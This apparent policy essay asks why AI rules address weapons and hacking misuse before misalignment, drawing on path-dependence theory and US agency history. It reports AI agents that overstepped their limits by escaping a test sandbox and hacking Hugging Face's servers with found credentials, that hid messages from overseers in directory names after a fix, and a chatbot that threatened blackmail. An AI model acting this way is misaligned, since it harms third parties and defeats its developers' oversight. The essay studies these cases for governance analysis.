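# Institutional inheritance as an explanation for misuse-first AI regulation

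## Which AI risks national rules cover, and what needs explaining

Since 2023, governments have written a growing number of rules for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering chemistry questions. Many national rules deal first with people who use AI to make weapons or break into computer networks, and only later, if at all, with AI systems that act against the intentions of the companies that made them. One explanation is that governments already had agencies and laws for weapons and hacking, but had neither for AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. The two main rival explanations are the evidence officials demand before they regulate and lobbying by the AI industry.

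### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, states that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In the simple case, a gang has a model write the malicious code for a break-in, the model does as instructed, and the fault lies with the gang.

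Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", although nobody had asked it for threats. Such behaviour can arise because developers reward an imperfect measure of what they want, or because a system learns the wrong thing from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

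Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. Misalignment makes it more likely, and "loss of control" is the usual term for this danger in statutes and codes. Writers disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that some require that people have no clear path to regaining control, while the definition in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that. They propose three degrees of loss of control, ranging from deviations that people contain fairly easily to human extinction.

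Nothing near the top of that scale has happened. OpenAI described a small, partial instance in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May 2026, AI agents in training that the company meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Engineers rebuilt the server in early July, which also wiped the messages. By 8 July, agents had a new message board running, with the text written as directory names. The correction had not lasted, although OpenAI began shutting down the test runs later that month.

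The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control in the severe sense. The July episode does not refute that judgement, but one of the claims supporting it, that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", now looks much weaker.

One case involving the same agents belongs under two headings. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then ran commands on its servers through previously unknown flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning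 and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages and 700 taking part in the attack. OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and later wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The harm to Hugging Face was hacking, which criminal law defined long ago as unauthorised access to a computer. The cause on OpenAI's side was misalignment, since its agents used means that nobody intended. A rule against hacking may therefore cover the harm but not the cause. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This wording requires someone to have used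 the AI, and it is far from clear that OpenAI "used" its agents against Hugging Face in the sense a prosecutor would need.

### What it takes to cover a risk

A rule covers a risk when it defines the risk so that officials can recognise it, makes a body responsible for it, and creates a duty or power that takes effect when a case meets the definition. A strategy paper that mentions loss of control does not cover that risk, and neither does an institute that studies it but cannot impose requirements.

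In practice, some of these elements are often present without the others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that three quarters of the binding instruments in its sample impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI, and that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its own findings.

Misuse-first regulation consists of rules that define misuse risks, assign them to a responsible body and set a duty or procedure for them before doing the same for misalignment, or instead of doing so. The definition includes procedures, even weak ones, because it would otherwise exclude most US federal policy. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the defence of classified networks, sets the level of hacking ability at which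 a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access to the model, but they don't have to. The order thus provides a threshold, a responsible agency and a procedure for hacking ability, but its text in the Federal Register does not mention misalignment or loss of control.

A threshold of this kind measures a model's skill, regardless of who directs the model. It can therefore catch a model that hacks unasked, but only if the model is skilled enough. An obedient model with enough skill also meets the threshold, while a somewhat less skilled one that habitually breaks out of its test environment does not.

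### The pattern in five regimes

| Regime | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | NSA threshold for hacking ability; priority for AI-aided computer crime | Absent from the June 2026 order; company pledges in a September accord | Criminal law binds; early access and the accord are voluntary |
| European Union | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons on the list of systemic risks | Loss of control on the same list | AI Act duties bind; the detailed code binds only signatories |
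| United Kingdom | Prohibitions through sector rules only | State institute records unsanctioned actions by agents in tests | No binding duty on developers to evaluate models |
| China | Expert opinion: among the most pressing concerns | Expert opinion: poorly understood, needs advance assessment | None (opinion, not law) |
| California | Within "catastrophic risk" | Loss of control among reportable "critical safety incidents" | Statute binds |

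The pattern is strongest in US federal policy and weaker in the EU and California. Stix and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out duties under the AI Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate, and that California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report. At least on paper, both regimes cover loss of control alongside misuse, and any explanation of misuse-first regulation has to account for them.

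One federal agreement comes much closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the June order. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" and to make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. However, the companies' own teams, their boards and outside auditors are responsible for the checking, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. By the test of coverage, it supplies a rough definition but no public duty or power.

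The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Its AI Security Institute examines misaligned behaviour, and in July 2026 it published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Britain also has little that obliges developers to act on the institute's findings, so its coverage of misalignment is more thin than misuse-first.

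The entries for China carry less weight than the others. They come from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a group led jointly by scholars in Beijing and Cambridge. Its writers state that they do not represent any country's position. They place misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns because these already do real harm. They list loss of control under catastrophic risks, whose triggers they consider insufficiently understood. This is evidence of how one group of experts ranks the dangers, and Chinese law may well rank them differently.

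### How much regulation, and regulation of what

The puzzle is why existing AI regulation favours some risks over others. People often confuse this with the separate question of why there is so little AI regulation.

The administration's reluctance to regulate AI developers explains why it does not require licences, but not why the NSA has a threshold for hacking ability while no agency has one for misalignment. The June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and says its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An administration with these views will not write many binding rules for AI developers.

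A new government's dislike of regulation can reduce the number of AI rules without changing the balance between misuse and misalignment rules. Suppose that misuse rules are four times as likely as misalignment rules, and that this dislike halves the chance of every rule. Misuse rules are still four times as likely.

The amount a government regulates can affect which risks its rules cover in one way. If officials adopt a rule only when the case for it is strong enough, a stricter standard eliminates the rules with the weaker case first, and a government that regulates very little may end up regulating only misuse. But misuse rules must then have had a stronger case, or an easier path to adoption, before the standard became stricter. That earlier difference needs explaining, and the three explanations attribute it to different causes.

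The inheritance explanation attributes the focus on misuse to how governments were already organised. Weapons and hacking were covered by bodies with a mandate, staff and legal powers, and by legal categories such as the controlled export or unauthorised computer access, so officials could pass the AI version of each problem to people already working on the old one. No such body existed for misalignment, and nobody in government had the job of defining it.

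The evidence explanation is that officials begin with the risks they can prove. Attackers demonstrably use AI, whereas the case for worrying about loss of control has rested largely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) stresses that it remains uncertain how to measure dangerous properties in a model, or even which properties should cause alarm. Under this explanation, a careful government would start with misuse even if all its agencies were new.

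According to the lobbying explanation, companies have reason to accept rules on misuse and oppose rules on misalignment. Rules on misuse mostly burden criminals, foreign buyers and customers, while rules on misalignment affect a company's own training methods, internal tests and release dates. A general dislike of regulation would explain only how much regulation there is, not which risks it covers.

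These explanations can all be true, and they are not fully independent. An agency that has tracked hackers for decades also produces evidence about hackers, so some of the apparent difference in evidence may come from inherited institutions. Governments may also have built those agencies because the evidence of harm was good.

The inheritance argument has no single canonical author. It combines long-standing political science research on how institutions outlive their first purpose and take on others with recent comparative work on AI rules. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, observed that the US administration appears to govern AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and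 procurement instead of a new regulatory regime. Both findings concern the channels governments use to regulate AI, but neither establishes that these channels are why the rules addressed misuse first. The twenty-jurisdiction sample cannot settle that question because it leaves out the United States, China and every instrument on defence or national security.

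## How inherited agencies and legal categories could decide which risks are regulated

Inherited agencies and laws affect who handles a new problem, how officials define it and which parts of it they regulate. Political scientists described how old commitments constrain policy long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Rose (1990), in *Inheritance Before Choice in Public policy*, argued that incoming politicians have to accept commitments already fixed in laws, organisations and budgets, and used forty years of British spending data to test how long such commitments last. Page (2023), in *Inheritance, choice and change*, quotes Rose's summary that policy makers "are heirs before they are choosers".

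Rose was writing about old programmes that continue. The theory can explain AI rules only if old commitments also shape how a government responds to a problem that did not exist when it made those commitments.

### Why old arrangements keep their hold

This kind of process is usually called path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term narrowly for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching becomes harder. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one black and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is black, the chance of black on the next draw is two in three, and after a second black it is three in four. The proportion of each colour eventually settles at a level that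 nobody can predict beforehand and that depends mostly on the early draws.

AI policy began with institutions better suited to handling misuse than misalignment. This can be modeled as an urn in which black balls represent misuse, red balls represent misalignment, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same color. If nine of the first ten balls are black, the expected share of black stays at nine tenths however many draws follow, so on average the process preserves the imbalance without increasing it. If the urn starts with no red balls, red is never drawn. Misalignment in 2023 was close to this second case, because no agency could take it on and so none could gain experience with it. The model omits a legislature's ability to add a red ball at any time.

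Pierson borrows the economist Brian Arthur's list of conditions that produce such processes, all of which are easy to find in security agencies. Set-up costs are high, since a laboratory cleared for work on pathogens or warheads takes years to build but costs little to use for one more question. Staff get better with practice. Companies and allied governments adjust to whichever agency exists, which makes it more useful to keep. And people who expect an agency to end up in charge bring their problems to it early, which makes that outcome more likely. Competition corrects some bad early choices in markets, but Pierson argues that this correction is much weaker in politics, where officials have short time horizons and the rules usually favour whatever is already in place.

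Old policies also change who takes part in politics. Weir and Skocpol (1985), in *State Structures and the Possibilities for “Keynesian” Responses to the Great Depression*, asked why Sweden, Britain and the United States reacted so differently to the mass unemployment of the 1930s. Bengtsson (2015), in *Keynesianism i Storbritannien, USA och Sverige på 1930-talet*, summarises the outcome as a "social" form of Keynesianism (using the government's budget to keep up demand) in Sweden and a "commercial" form, built on tax cuts and consumer spending, in the United States. Farm policy was part of the reason. As Pierson (1993) recounts the argument in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Swedish price supports appealed to small farmers and helped ally them with urban workers. American farm programmes brought together large cotton growers and better-off grain farmers, whose organisation went on to oppose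 many urban liberal measures.

Weir and Skocpol call such after-effects "policy legacies". Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, objected that the term leaves open why some legacies are more influential than others. This is a serious gap for AI, because every large government inherits hundreds of agencies, including several for consumer products and transport, and the theory needs to explain why AI was assigned to the ones concerned with weapons and hacking.

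Skocpol offers part of an answer in *Bringing the State Back In*, where she argues that officials mostly attempt what looks feasible with the means they have, and that those means differ greatly between policy fields. One study she cites found that the US government had a strong capacity to intervene abroad but a limited capacity to plan at home. Such a government would find it easier to keep an AI model from a foreign army than to supervise how a domestic company trains one.

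### How an old law comes to cover a new thing

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways in which rules change. In conversion, officials put an existing rule to a new purpose without changing its text; in layering, they add new rules to old ones that remain in force; in drift, they leave a rule alone while changing circumstances alter its effect; and in displacement, they replace the rule. Their best example of expansive reinterpretation is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress made it weak in 1964, more or less by design, but its officials then worked with civil rights groups and the courts until the weak law supported one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

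They also say that conversion is likely where officials have wide discretion and opponents have few chances to block them, and that layering is more likely where officials have little discretion and opponents can block a great deal. US export control law gives the executive wide discretion, and Congress need not vote on each new use, so conversion is easy. An agency with power over misalignment would need a statute and a budget, and opponents in Congress have many chances to block both. Computer-crime law may be drifting. Congress wrote it for people who break into computers, and it covers less of the problem as AI agents carry out more break-ins without instruction.

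At the international level, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar choice between reinterpreting a rule, adding to it and writing a new framework. Lawyers can reinterpret the principles of humanitarian law to cover autonomous weapons. States amended the Vienna road traffic convention in 2015 to deal with self-driving vehicles. The European Union wrote its AI Act, which shows that governments do sometimes take the slow route of creating a new framework.

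The institution that handles a problem also affects how people describe it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), call an institution with authority over an issue a "venue". For years, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee oversaw civilian nuclear power in the United States, and people discussed it mainly in terms of its technical and economic promise. After opponents brought it before courts, state regulators and other committees, the discussion focused mainly on its hazards, and policy turned against it.

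Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) comes closest to the AI case. Gusfield studied drinking and driving and asked why Americans blamed road deaths on drunk drivers and so seldom on car design or the lack of a bus home. He argued that some groups "own" a public problem, meaning that others accept their account of what the problem is and who should act. Police and courts deal with culpable people, so a problem they own tends to be blamed on someone. An agency that deals mainly with smugglers, spies and hackers will likewise tend to see an AI model as something such people might use.

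### From an old mandate to a new rule

Together, these ideas give a sequence that begins when officials learn of a danger and ask which existing mandate might cover it, mainly to save time. Stix (2021) observes in *Foundations for the Future* that governments have often relied on existing bodies and legal texts during unexpected change, since this can be quicker than developing something new. However, Stix also thinks that building a new body can be cheaper than remaking an old one.

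An existing mandate already specifies when officials may act, what they may act against, and which remedies they may use, such as refusing a licence or prosecuting. A new law would have to define all of these. The agency that holds the mandate also has staff, money and, in security matters, classified information. Government weapons scientists can judge whether a model's advice about a warhead is accurate, but most companies can't because the relevant designs are classified. With misalignment, a regulator would start out knowing less than the company, which holds the training records and the logs of internal tests.

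Officials then describe the risk in terms that their mandate covers. Hall says policymakers work within a framework of ideas that defines even what the problem is, and stretch that framework when something doesn't fit. Officials turn a broad worry about dangerous AI into narrower questions, such as whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent and who can obtain the model. This need not be cynical, because those questions have answers that an agency can act on.

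No official is responsible for whatever the new description leaves out, so nobody has to report on it, request money for it or explain to a legislature why nothing happened. Skocpol cites a study of American cities by Matthew Crenson, who found that party machines preferred issues that let them hand out favours to particular businesses and districts. Clean air benefits everybody at once, so the machines tried to avoid the subject. Governments could neglect misalignment in much the same way, without anybody deciding it was unimportant.

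The early part of this sequence is common, judging by the old mandates that Schwab and colleagues found. Whether the rest follows depends on how well a given risk fits the existing mandate.

### Two risks and four slots

Breaking a legal category into its parts makes Hall's question about legacies easier to answer. Laws that control weapons technology have roughly four parts: a controlled item, a forbidden user or use, an event that triggers the law, and a remedy. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

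| Slot | A model helps a foreign weapons programme | A model deceives its own developer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Weights, software or technical know-how | The same weights; no list describes a tendency to deceive |
| Forbidden user or use | A blacklisted buyer; work on a weapon | None: the lawful owner is testing its own product |
| Triggering event | Export, or transfer to a foreign national | None in control law; the developer may not even know |
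| Remedy | Licence refusal, fines, prison | Retraining, delay or withdrawal, which export officials have no general power to order |

Weapons misuse fits existing law well partly because US export rules contain catch-all clauses. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows that the buyer will use the item to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials can therefore act without first deciding how to classify an AI model, as long as they can identify a buyer and a purpose. They applied export controls to two Claude models in June 2026. The fit is still imperfect, partly because export rules generally exempt published information and lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot's answer to a foreign customer counts as a transfer of technology.

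Deception doesn't fit the first slot because export lists describe goods by properties that an engineer can measure, such as speed, range or purity. An honest model and a deceptive one may have the same size, the same design and nearly the same test scores. Given the uncertainty about measurement that Ball and Ramakrishnan stressed, a drafter who wanted to list "deceptive models" would have few measurable properties to specify. The second slot requires a bad actor outside the company, which this case lacks. The third requires a visible event, and successful deception doesn't produce one.

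Other laws do not help much. Fraud requires a person who intends to deceive, and a model is not a legal person. Consumer law may apply if the company repeats the model's falsehoods to its customers, but the offence is then the company's own statement. A negligence claim requires an injury. These laws become useful only after the deception has led to a more familiar harm, for which an agency probably already exists.

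A rule is easy to write when a risk fits existing agencies and legal categories, but it may not reduce the danger. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubted that restricting language models would do much against biological weapons if an attacker could find the same information elsewhere. They suggested that laboratories and suppliers of materials might be better targets for regulation. Their comparison of ChatGPT with Wikipedia is out of date because models have improved so much since then, but their general point still holds.

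### Engineered crops as plant pests

The United States had already gone through this sequence with genetic engineering. By the mid-1980s companies wanted to test engineered plants and microbes outdoors, and Congress had passed no law about them. In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that existing laws would mostly be enough, because the product mattered rather than the technique used to make it. Agencies divided the field according to their existing statutes. The Environmental Protection Agency treated engineered microbes as pesticides or new chemical substances. The Food and Drug Administration later treated the DNA engineers insert into animals as a veterinary drug.

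The Department of Agriculture took charge of engineered crops, using its powers under the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, a law against insects, fungi and other organisms that damage plants. Because a crop such as maize is not itself a plant pest, the department's 1987 rule also considered the organisms used to engineer it. The rule covered an engineered plant if officials had reason to believe it might be a pest and if the plant itself, the source of its new genes or the carrier that delivered them belonged to a listed group of pests.

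For years this legal definition covered nearly every engineered crop, mostly because of common laboratory methods rather than any danger the crops posed. The standard way to insert genes relied on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours on plants, and many engineers also used a genetic switch from a virus that infects cauliflowers. Developers therefore needed permission for field trials and had to petition the department before they could sell freely.

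Scotts developed two herbicide-resistant grasses that raised the same main worry, that they would spread and be hard to kill, but only one needed a permit. Its golf-course bentgrass contained genetic material from listed plant pests, so the US Department of Agriculture regulated it, and Scotts paid a $500,000 penalty in 2007 after the grass spread from trials in Oregon. The company then engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to resist the same herbicide, but it took the genes from other plants and shot them into the cells on tiny metal particles. In July 2011 the department confirmed that its plant-pest rules did not apply to the bluegrass.

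Even when a crop was reviewed, the review was narrow. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled on an alfalfa engineered to survive the same herbicide. It held that once the department had found that the alfalfa was not a plant pest, the department had no power to keep regulating it because of cross-pollination or heavier herbicide use, the harms that had concerned the farmers and campaigners who sued.

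Congress gave the department a way to replace the ingredient test in 2000, when the Plant Protection Act granted it power over noxious weeds as well as pests. The department proposed to use that power for engineered plants in 2008 and again in 2017, but withdrew both proposals. In May 2020 it adopted a rule based on the plant and its new trait instead of the ingredients, with exemptions for changes that ordinary breeding could have produced. A federal court in California struck down this rule in December 2024, which restored the ingredient test the department had first adopted thirty-seven years earlier.

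The Reagan White House disliked new regulation and wanted biotechnology to grow, which is enough to explain why it asked for no new law. But only the plant-pest category explains why bentgrass needed a permit and bluegrass did not. The European Community responded to the same technology with a 1990 directive specifically on the release of genetically modified organisms. So the United States' reliance on existing agencies and legal categories was a choice in 1986, though it became much harder to reverse afterwards.

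### Regulators of accidents

Misalignment resembles an accident more than a crime, and governments already have plenty of agencies that deal with accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs before the aircraft carry passengers. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause without having to find anyone at fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors on the assumption that valves stick and operators misread their instruments. If such agencies were available, it seems odd to claim that no existing kind of regulator was suited to misalignment.

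US agencies that regulate accidents each cover particular products, such as aircraft, reactors, medical devices or cars, and none has a mandate for accidents in general. This can be checked because AI is now used in some of those products. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, whether or not anyone meant harm. An AI system that misjudges a pedestrian therefore falls under an existing regulator because it is part of a car, while a chatbot that misleads its developer is not part of any product that an accident regulator covers.

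This only partly defends the theory. Congress could have created a body on the aviation model, just as it created the aviation and nuclear regulators. It put the Commerce Department in charge of air safety in 1926, when commercial flying was barely an industry. The lack of a responsible agency explains why officials did not deal with misalignment in the first months after they heard of it, but not why there was still no such agency three years later. Set-up costs and the many chances to block a bill in Congress account for some of the delay, but a lack of convincing evidence or opposition from companies might also have contributed. The inheritance explanation therefore has to be combined with rival explanations.

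### What would refute the theory

A harder objection is that almost any outcome can pass for inherited. A security agency taking up AI can be called inheritance, but so can a government creating a new agency, because some older law or ministry will have influenced its design. Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, complain that writers use the concept to mean many different things, often just a vague notion that history matters. Pierson had already warned political scientists in *When Effect Becomes Cause* that a label can easily replace an argument.

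The four slots offer some protection against explaining choices after the fact, because researchers can fill them in before looking at what a government did. The theory predicts that governments will regulate a risk early if it fills all four slots, and late or never if it fills one or none. It would count against the theory if governments regulated badly fitting risks as quickly as well-fitting ones, or if countries with very different agencies ended up regulating the same risks. It would also count against the theory if a new AI agency, free to choose its priorities, still put weapons and hacking first, which would suggest that officials were following the evidence all along.

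Sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people, are at least one case that fits this explanation poorly. No existing federal agency or legal category in the United States clearly covered them, yet Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made publishing them a crime and required platforms to remove them. The act relied on an existing enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission, but Congress had to write the offence and the removal duty. The large number of victims and anger in both parties apparently made up for the poor fit. The theory can therefore claim that a weak inheritance may slow a rule down, but not that it always prevents one.

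Another weakness is that nobody wrote down the theory's predictions before most of the events that might confirm them. A match with the record of 2023 to 2026 therefore supports the theory less than a successful forecast would.

### Predictions

The theory predicts that AI rules will appear first where the executive can act under existing laws, and in the order in which risks fit those laws. Rules on AI help with weapons and hacking should come before rules on misalignment, and before rules on kinds of misuse that lack a strong agency, such as the covert manipulation of voters. The lobbying explanation gives no particular reason to expect this difference between kinds of misuse, since companies can blame the customer for either. Rules on misalignment should come only once a legislature acts. Under the evidence explanation, a run of convincing findings about misalignment should lead to rules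 on it soon afterwards, whichever agencies exist.

If the inheritance explanation is right, AI rules should differ between countries according to the agencies and legal categories each country inherited. Regulators would worry about who obtains a model in countries where the strongest relevant institutions are intelligence services and export-control offices. Product-safety authorities are used to checking whether a machine behaves as its maker promised, so where they are strongest, the rules would cover misalignment earlier and treat it like a product defect. These differences should be small if officials everywhere respond mainly to the same body of research.

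The theory's sharpest prediction is that when an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended, officials will classify the incident by the type of harm. If AI agents broke into a company's servers, the case would go to prosecutors and cybersecurity agencies, and officials would make demands about passwords, software flaws and the isolation of test machines. The developer, and any outside researchers it let in, would be left to investigate why the agents behaved as they did. The theory would be in doubt if, within months, a government gave a public body the power to investigate that question and to order changes in how the developer trains its models.

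## How US weapons and cyber agencies took up AI risks

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included both misuse and loss of control. The term covered large, broadly trained models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

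A model that deceives people to escape their oversight is a severe case of misalignment, so US officials had an official text that covered misalignment from the start. The inheritance explanation predicts that they would still do more about weapons and hacking than about misalignment.

### Who received which task in 2023

Biden gave the work on AI weapons risks mostly to departments that already dealt with weapons. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan and begin building tools for judging whether a model's answers could create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, using existing solutions where possible. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then had to advise the president on overseeing models that might pose this risk. The Defense Department had to commission a study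 of biological risks from the National Academies of Sciences, and the White House science office had to draw up a screening scheme for companies that sell made-to-order DNA.

Many agencies also had to address hacking. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Agencies responsible for infrastructure such as power and banking had to assess how AI might expose that infrastructure to attack. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had to run a pilot project using AI to find flaws in government software.

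The order gave no agency a comparable assignment on evasion of human control. The risk appears only in a list of test results that developers had to report to Commerce, which included "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning a model copying itself to other machines. Companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement agency, also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The order's definition of red-teaming included a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so NIST could have addressed misalignment. But the draft guidance on dual-use models that NIST's new AI Safety Institute published in July 2024 was about managing misuse.

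The reporting thresholds show the same difference in attention. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials had a particular biological harm in mind and could lower the threshold to address it. They made no adjustment for models likely to deceive, and few researchers in 2023 could have told them what to adjust.

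A year later, the White House reported that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then. The safety achievements it listed included the Energy Department's tests of models for nuclear risk, the DNA screening scheme and the two software pilots. None of them dealt specifically with models that evade control, a problem Biden had not asked anyone to work on.

### What the agencies already had

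The Energy Department was perhaps the agency best suited to take up AI risks. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US stockpile of warheads and employs weapons designers with high security clearances. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The courts have never fully settled how far that rule can bind private citizens. The rule is convenient for AI regulation because a model's answer about a warhead could fall into an existing legal category.

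The NSA was founded in 1952, and a 1990 presidential directive made its director the "National Manager" for the security of the government's most sensitive systems. Its intelligence work gave it staff with security clearances who can recognize a skilled attack, and secret techniques to compare with those a model produces. It announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, a month before Biden's executive order on AI.

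The Department of Homeland Security was stronger on computer networks than on biology. Congress created the department in 2002 and its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in 2018. A 2014 law on federal information security lets the department issue binding directives to civilian agencies about their computers. The department also had threat analysts and an office for countering weapons of mass destruction. But the health and agriculture departments license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, so no single department combined the legal authority, the laboratories and the classified data.

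The Commerce Department relied on emergency laws. Its power to demand reports from AI developers came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry towards military needs. The cloud rules rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the usual basis for sanctions, and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in 2015. Commerce put these existing powers to a new use without a vote in Congress, which is a nearly pure case of conversion.

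The AI Safety Institute was the closest thing to a US agency for the risk of AI evading human control. Vice President Harris announced it in November 2023, at the time of Britain's AI summit. It had no statute of its own, could not compel developers to act, and had no secret archive on deceptive models comparable to the NNSA's archive on warheads.

### Four risks in a Senate framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King outlined a law that might have filled this gap (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). Their framework would have gone further than Biden's order by requiring developers of the largest models to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. However, the licensing review would have considered only whether a model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. When the senators described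 Biden's order, they mentioned CBRN and cyber risks but not evasion of control.

The senators' evidence came largely from the security agencies. Their letter cites the Defense, State and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies, CISA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the director of the FBI. Each had warned about the kind of threat it already monitored. No agency monitored models for deception of their developers, so the senators had no equivalent official warning to cite. Existing agencies can therefore influence a new law even if they never receive the power to enforce it.

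The senators considered four options for overseeing frontier models. The first was an interagency committee modelled on the body that reviews foreign investment. The second was the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the export-control office. The third was the Energy Department, for its supercomputers and its experience with nuclear secrets. The fourth was a new agency, because frontier models "pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

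This last option doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the inheritance explanation, because senators who were willing to create an agency were not limited to risks that an existing agency could take on. Yet they fixed the list of risks before choosing which body would oversee them, and they suggested staffing that body partly with biosecurity, chemical, cyber and nuclear specialists on loan from elsewhere in government. A new agency would have started with much of the old agencies' expertise and no freedom to choose other priorities. It would have had to report to Congress on unforeseen risks, which left some room to address misalignment later.

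In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote to Romney's office about the omission. MIRI (2024) mainly wanted developers to test for "model autonomy", for instance whether a model would launch a cyberattack to gain resources or copy itself out of the company's control. It wanted the tests to begin during training, since a model can cause this kind of harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to monitor for such behaviour. But MIRI conceded that these tests are harder than tests for misuse. The tester has to find out everything the model is capable of doing, rather than only what a person can get out of it.

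### Secret tests and open tests

In October 2024 the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies willing to have the government test their models before release. The institute was to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days it had to seek tests of at least two frontier models, including whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the building of other dangerous models.

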